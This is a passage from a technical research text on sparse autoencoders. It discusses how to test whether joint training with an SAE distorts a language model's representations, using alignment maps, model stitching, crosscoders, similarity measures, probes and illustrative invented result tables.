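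Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, align models by running the same text through both and fitting an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus an offset, in each direction. Suppose $x_J \approx A x_C + a$ turns a control activation into a joint one, and $x_C \approx B x_J + b$ turns it back. For an SAE with encoder offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ and decoder offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ that was trained on the joint model, the version for the control model is

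$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}A, \quad b'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}a + b_{\text{enc}}, \quad W'_{\text{dec}} = B\,W_{\text{dec}}, \quad b'_{\text{dec}} = B\,b_{\text{dec}} + b.$$

The new SAE translates the activation, encodes and decodes it, and translates the result back. Chen, Merullo and colleagues found that SAEs moved this way did better than random ones but worse than SAEs trained on the destination model. Some loss is therefore normal, and moving SAEs between two control models shows how much to expect.

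An affine map can hide some of the distortion. If joint training made two overlapping feature directions orthogonal, for example, the map can tilt them back. The researcher should therefore also fit a stricter map that allows only a rotation, a uniform change of scale and an offset. If an SAE transfers well with the affine map but badly with the stricter one, that suggests joint training stretched or skewed the space.

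Alignment sometimes fails. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) fitted linear maps from various models to Llama-3.2-3B and tested how often a translated activation could be used to identify the matching text among 4,096. The success rate was at least 90% for some models and at most 5% for the rest. Models with the same design and training text should be easier to align than these, but the researcher should check the map on new text before blaming a bad score on the dictionary.

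The following loss gaps are invented. They are for fresh SAEs at the same L0, after alignment.

| Dictionary trained on | Control 1 | Control 2 | Joint 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Control 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Joint 1 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

When an SAE trained on one control is tested on the other, its gap is 0.10 or 0.11 larger than that of an SAE trained on the model being tested. The increase is also 0.10 or 0.11 when a control SAE is tested on the joint model, so the control dictionaries seem to cover the joint model's features about as well as they cover the other control's. But the increase is 0.27 or 0.28 when the joint SAE is tested on the controls. Its dictionary apparently lacks something that the controls use, as it would if joint training had dropped or merged features. The diagonal alone, where each SAE is tested on its own model, shows the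 gap falling from 0.30 to 0.18, which would have looked like an improvement.

#### Stitching the models themselves

The same maps can be used for model stitching, a test without SAEs in which the lower layers of one model feed the upper layers of another. When Chen, Merullo and colleagues fed GPT-2 small's activations into GPT-2 medium, the prediction loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone and 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone. The larger model could therefore use the translated activations but couldn't make up for what they lacked.

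To test joint training, a researcher would stitch control to control, joint to control, and control to joint. If a control's upper layers perform worse with the joint model's lower layers than with another control's, the joint model's lower layers may have lost information or may store it in a form that an affine map can't translate. Joint training can also shift computation between layers, so layer 4 of one model may not correspond to layer 4 of the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues choose the layer whose activations correlate best with those of the starting layer.

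### What pruned models show about reusing SAEs

Pruning sets some of a finished model's weights to zero. The pruned model largely keeps the original's coordinates, so researchers can apply an SAE trained on the original without aligning the two models first. The same should hold for a joint model made by lightly fine-tuning an ordinary one.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers of Gemma-2-2B, then compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned model. At layer 12, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream, and the new one explained 88.3%. The differences were larger for attention outputs (80.2% versus 85.9%) and feed-forward outputs (63.1% versus 75.0%). Measuring only one of these sites would have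 given a misleading idea of how much the model had changed.

In the residual stream, the original SAE raised the pruned model's loss from 3.125 to 3.234, while the new SAE raised it to 3.297. One possible reason is that the original SAE had more training. A similar imbalance in the joint-training protocol could make a fresh dictionary look worse for reasons unrelated to the model.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well even when the model is broken. Borobia and colleagues used a pruning method called Wanda to remove half the weights of Gemma 3 1B, which raised its perplexity from 64 to about 34,000. Google's existing SAE still left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1% before pruning. This may be because a few very large activations dominate the variance. A cross-application table based on explained variance could therefore show near-perfect transfer to a model that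 can barely predict text.

Their comparison of dictionaries also shows how sharing a seed can increase matching. When they trained separate SAEs on the original and lightly pruned models, 50% to 80% of the latents matched. They take this as a real effect well above the noise floor, because under 4% matched between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. But it would be odd for SAEs on two different models to agree far more than two SAEs on one model, unless they had something else in common. The SAEs for the original and pruned models both used seed 0, so they probably started from the same weights.

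Shared starting weights could also explain a surprising finding in the same study, that rarely active latents survived pruning best. In Gemma 3 1B, after pruning removed the smallest 30% of weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 15% of the most active fifth. Rare latents get fewer updates, so they may have stayed closer to the starting weights that both SAEs shared. Gerasimov and colleagues used different starting weights and found the reverse, with unstable latents active less than half as often as stable ones.

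### Crosscoders

A crosscoder avoids the alignment problem by learning one set of latents for two models at once. Each model has its own encoder and its own dictionary directions:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{C}_{\text{enc}}x_C + W^{J}_{\text{enc}}x_J + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x}_C = W^{C}_{\text{dec}}z + b^{C}_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \hat{x}_J = W^{J}_{\text{dec}}z + b^{J}_{\text{dec}}.$$

If $d_i^C$ and $d_i^J$ are latent $i$'s directions in the control and joint models, the relative decoder norm is

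$$r_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^J\rVert}{\lVert d_i^C\rVert + \lVert d_i^J\rVert}.$$

A value near 0 means the feature appears mainly in the control, a value near 1 means it appears mainly in the joint model, and 0.5 means it appears equally in both.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) uses crosscoders to follow grammatical features through the training of models with about a billion parameters. It compares checkpoints from the same run, so differences in the tokenizer or data can't explain the results. Matched control and joint models come close to ruling out such differences too. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) also tracks features across checkpoints and finds that most begin to form around a specific point. A similar study of joint training could show whether the SAE losses delay that point or prevent some features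 from forming.

Directions don't show whether a model uses a feature. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimate how much setting a latent to zero would change the model's preference for a correct completion over a wrong one, and compare the sizes of these effects across checkpoints. If a latent's effect is 0.3 in the control and 0.1 in the joint model, the joint model's share of the total effect is 0.1 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.25, even if $r_i$ is 0.5.

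A crosscoder could also reveal merged features. If two latents have directions at right angles in the control but almost parallel ones in the joint model, then the joint model barely distinguishes two features that are separate in the control. An SAE trained only on the joint model would not show this.

If all the joint model's activations are half as large as the other model's, every fully shared latent gets a relative norm of 0.33 instead of 0.5, so the researcher should first scale both models' activations to the same average size. The sparsity penalty grows with the length of a latent's direction in each model, so it can shrink a weak direction to zero and make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. A second crosscoder, trained on two control models, would show how many latents look exclusive without any joint training.

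### Measures that need no SAE

The crosscoder is also a sparse dictionary, and its losses are much like those used to train the joint model, so some measurements should not depend on sparse dictionaries.

Activation norms are the easiest to record. The researcher should plot their distribution over tokens at every layer during training, because an average can hide a few tokens with very large activations.

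**Effective dimension** shows how evenly the activations use the available space. If $v_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, one common measure is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio is 4 for four equal variances, but about 1.5 for variances of 13, 1, 1 and 1. A lower ratio after joint training could mean that the model has lost features, or only that the variance along one direction has grown, so the researcher should repeat the calculation without the largest direction.

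**Representation similarity** compares how two models arrange the same tokens, without matching their coordinates. Linear centred kernel alignment is a standard choice. With one row per token and the mean subtracted from each column, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 if the models differ only by a rotation and a uniform change of scale. A score of 0.8 between joint and control models means little if two controls also score 0.8, but it would be notable if they scored 0.95. High-variance directions dominate this measure too, so it could miss the loss of many weak features.

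Linear probes test whether the activations still contain specific information. They need labelled concepts, ideally both common and rare, chosen before anyone looks at the results. Probe training usually penalises large weights, which makes faint signals hard to use. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction lets a probe find these signals.

**Causal interventions** test whether the model uses the information a probe detects. A researcher can replace an activation's component along the probe's direction with the component from another sentence, such as one with a plural subject instead of a singular one, and check whether the predicted verb changes. If the probe works equally well in both models but the swap changes the verb only in the control, the joint model probably relies on another copy of the information.

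### Four ways the results could come out

The invented example continues with a joint run that used a ReLU SAE. All entries except probe accuracy are loss gaps at the same L0, averaged over five models. The first figure in the control row comes from the SAE of the stop-gradient runs.

| Result | SAE from the training run | Fresh ReLU SAEs | Fresh TopK SAEs | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
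| Control | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 92% |
| Joint, outcome A | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 92% |
| Joint, outcome B | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 92% |
| Joint, outcome C | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 92% |
| Joint, outcome D | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 81% |

**In outcome A, only the joint dictionary improves.** The model and its SAE have adapted to each other in a way that doesn't help independent SAEs. The joint dictionary's score may still be accurate. If it holds on new text, the activations do have a sparse description, but SAEs that start from random weights fail to find it. The researcher should train some independent SAEs for much longer and start others from a slightly altered copy of the joint dictionary. If only those started from the altered copy reach 0.15, the result depends on starting close to the joint dictionary.

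**In case B, every fresh dictionary improves.** The activations have become easier for SAEs in general to encode. Joint training produces a gain of 0.17 for the original SAE and 0.12 for the fresh ReLU SAEs, so the fresh ones get about 71% of the original's gain. The standard deviation between models is 0.02, which gives the 0.12 difference an uncertainty of about 0.013, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The random-dictionary models then show whether the joint SAE's particular directions were necessary, and the layers without SAE losses show whether the model has moved complexity elsewhere.

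**C. Only the same type of SAE improves.** The model has probably adapted to a weakness of that type. For example, the L1 penalty in a ReLU SAE suppresses weak features most, so a model trained with one could help it by strengthening those features. A TopK SAE would gain much less because it has no such penalty. A model trained with a TopK SAE might instead learn to have exactly $k$ active features on every token, which would suit other types less.

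**D. The dictionaries improve but the probes get worse.** The L0 and loss gap are as good as in outcome B, but the activations hold less information about the labelled concepts, or hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read. The researcher should check which concepts the probes do worse on and try the probes at later layers. If accuracy recovers there, the model has moved the computation to layers after the SAE. If it doesn't, and the model also predicts worse on text involving those concepts, joint training has probably removed something useful.

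Real results may well fall between these cases, and may differ from layer to layer.

### Distortion that all SAEs would share

Even outcome B, with unchanged probes, can't rule out distortion. SAEs of any seed, width or type are built on the assumption that an activation is a sum of a few directions. Most of them would also miss very weakly stored features and fail to separate merged ones.

More SAE-based tests would not necessarily help. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, dictionaries with largely random parts scored almost as well as fully trained ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights could get high automated interpretability scores, although few of their latents were stable across seeds. Stability is a better test in that case, but a feature that exists only because of joint training could also be stable across seeds.

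Suppose an ordinary model represents the months as 12 points around a circle, in two dimensions of its activations, and works out "three months after November" by rotating the circle. An SAE describes this awkwardly, with several latents that each cover an arc. Training the model jointly with an SAE might lead it to give each month its own direction and memorize the answers. Every new SAE trained on this model would then have a clean latent for each month, and probes would identify the months as accurately as before. These SAEs and probes would describe the joint model correctly, but they wouldn't show that an ordinary model does the calculation with a circle.
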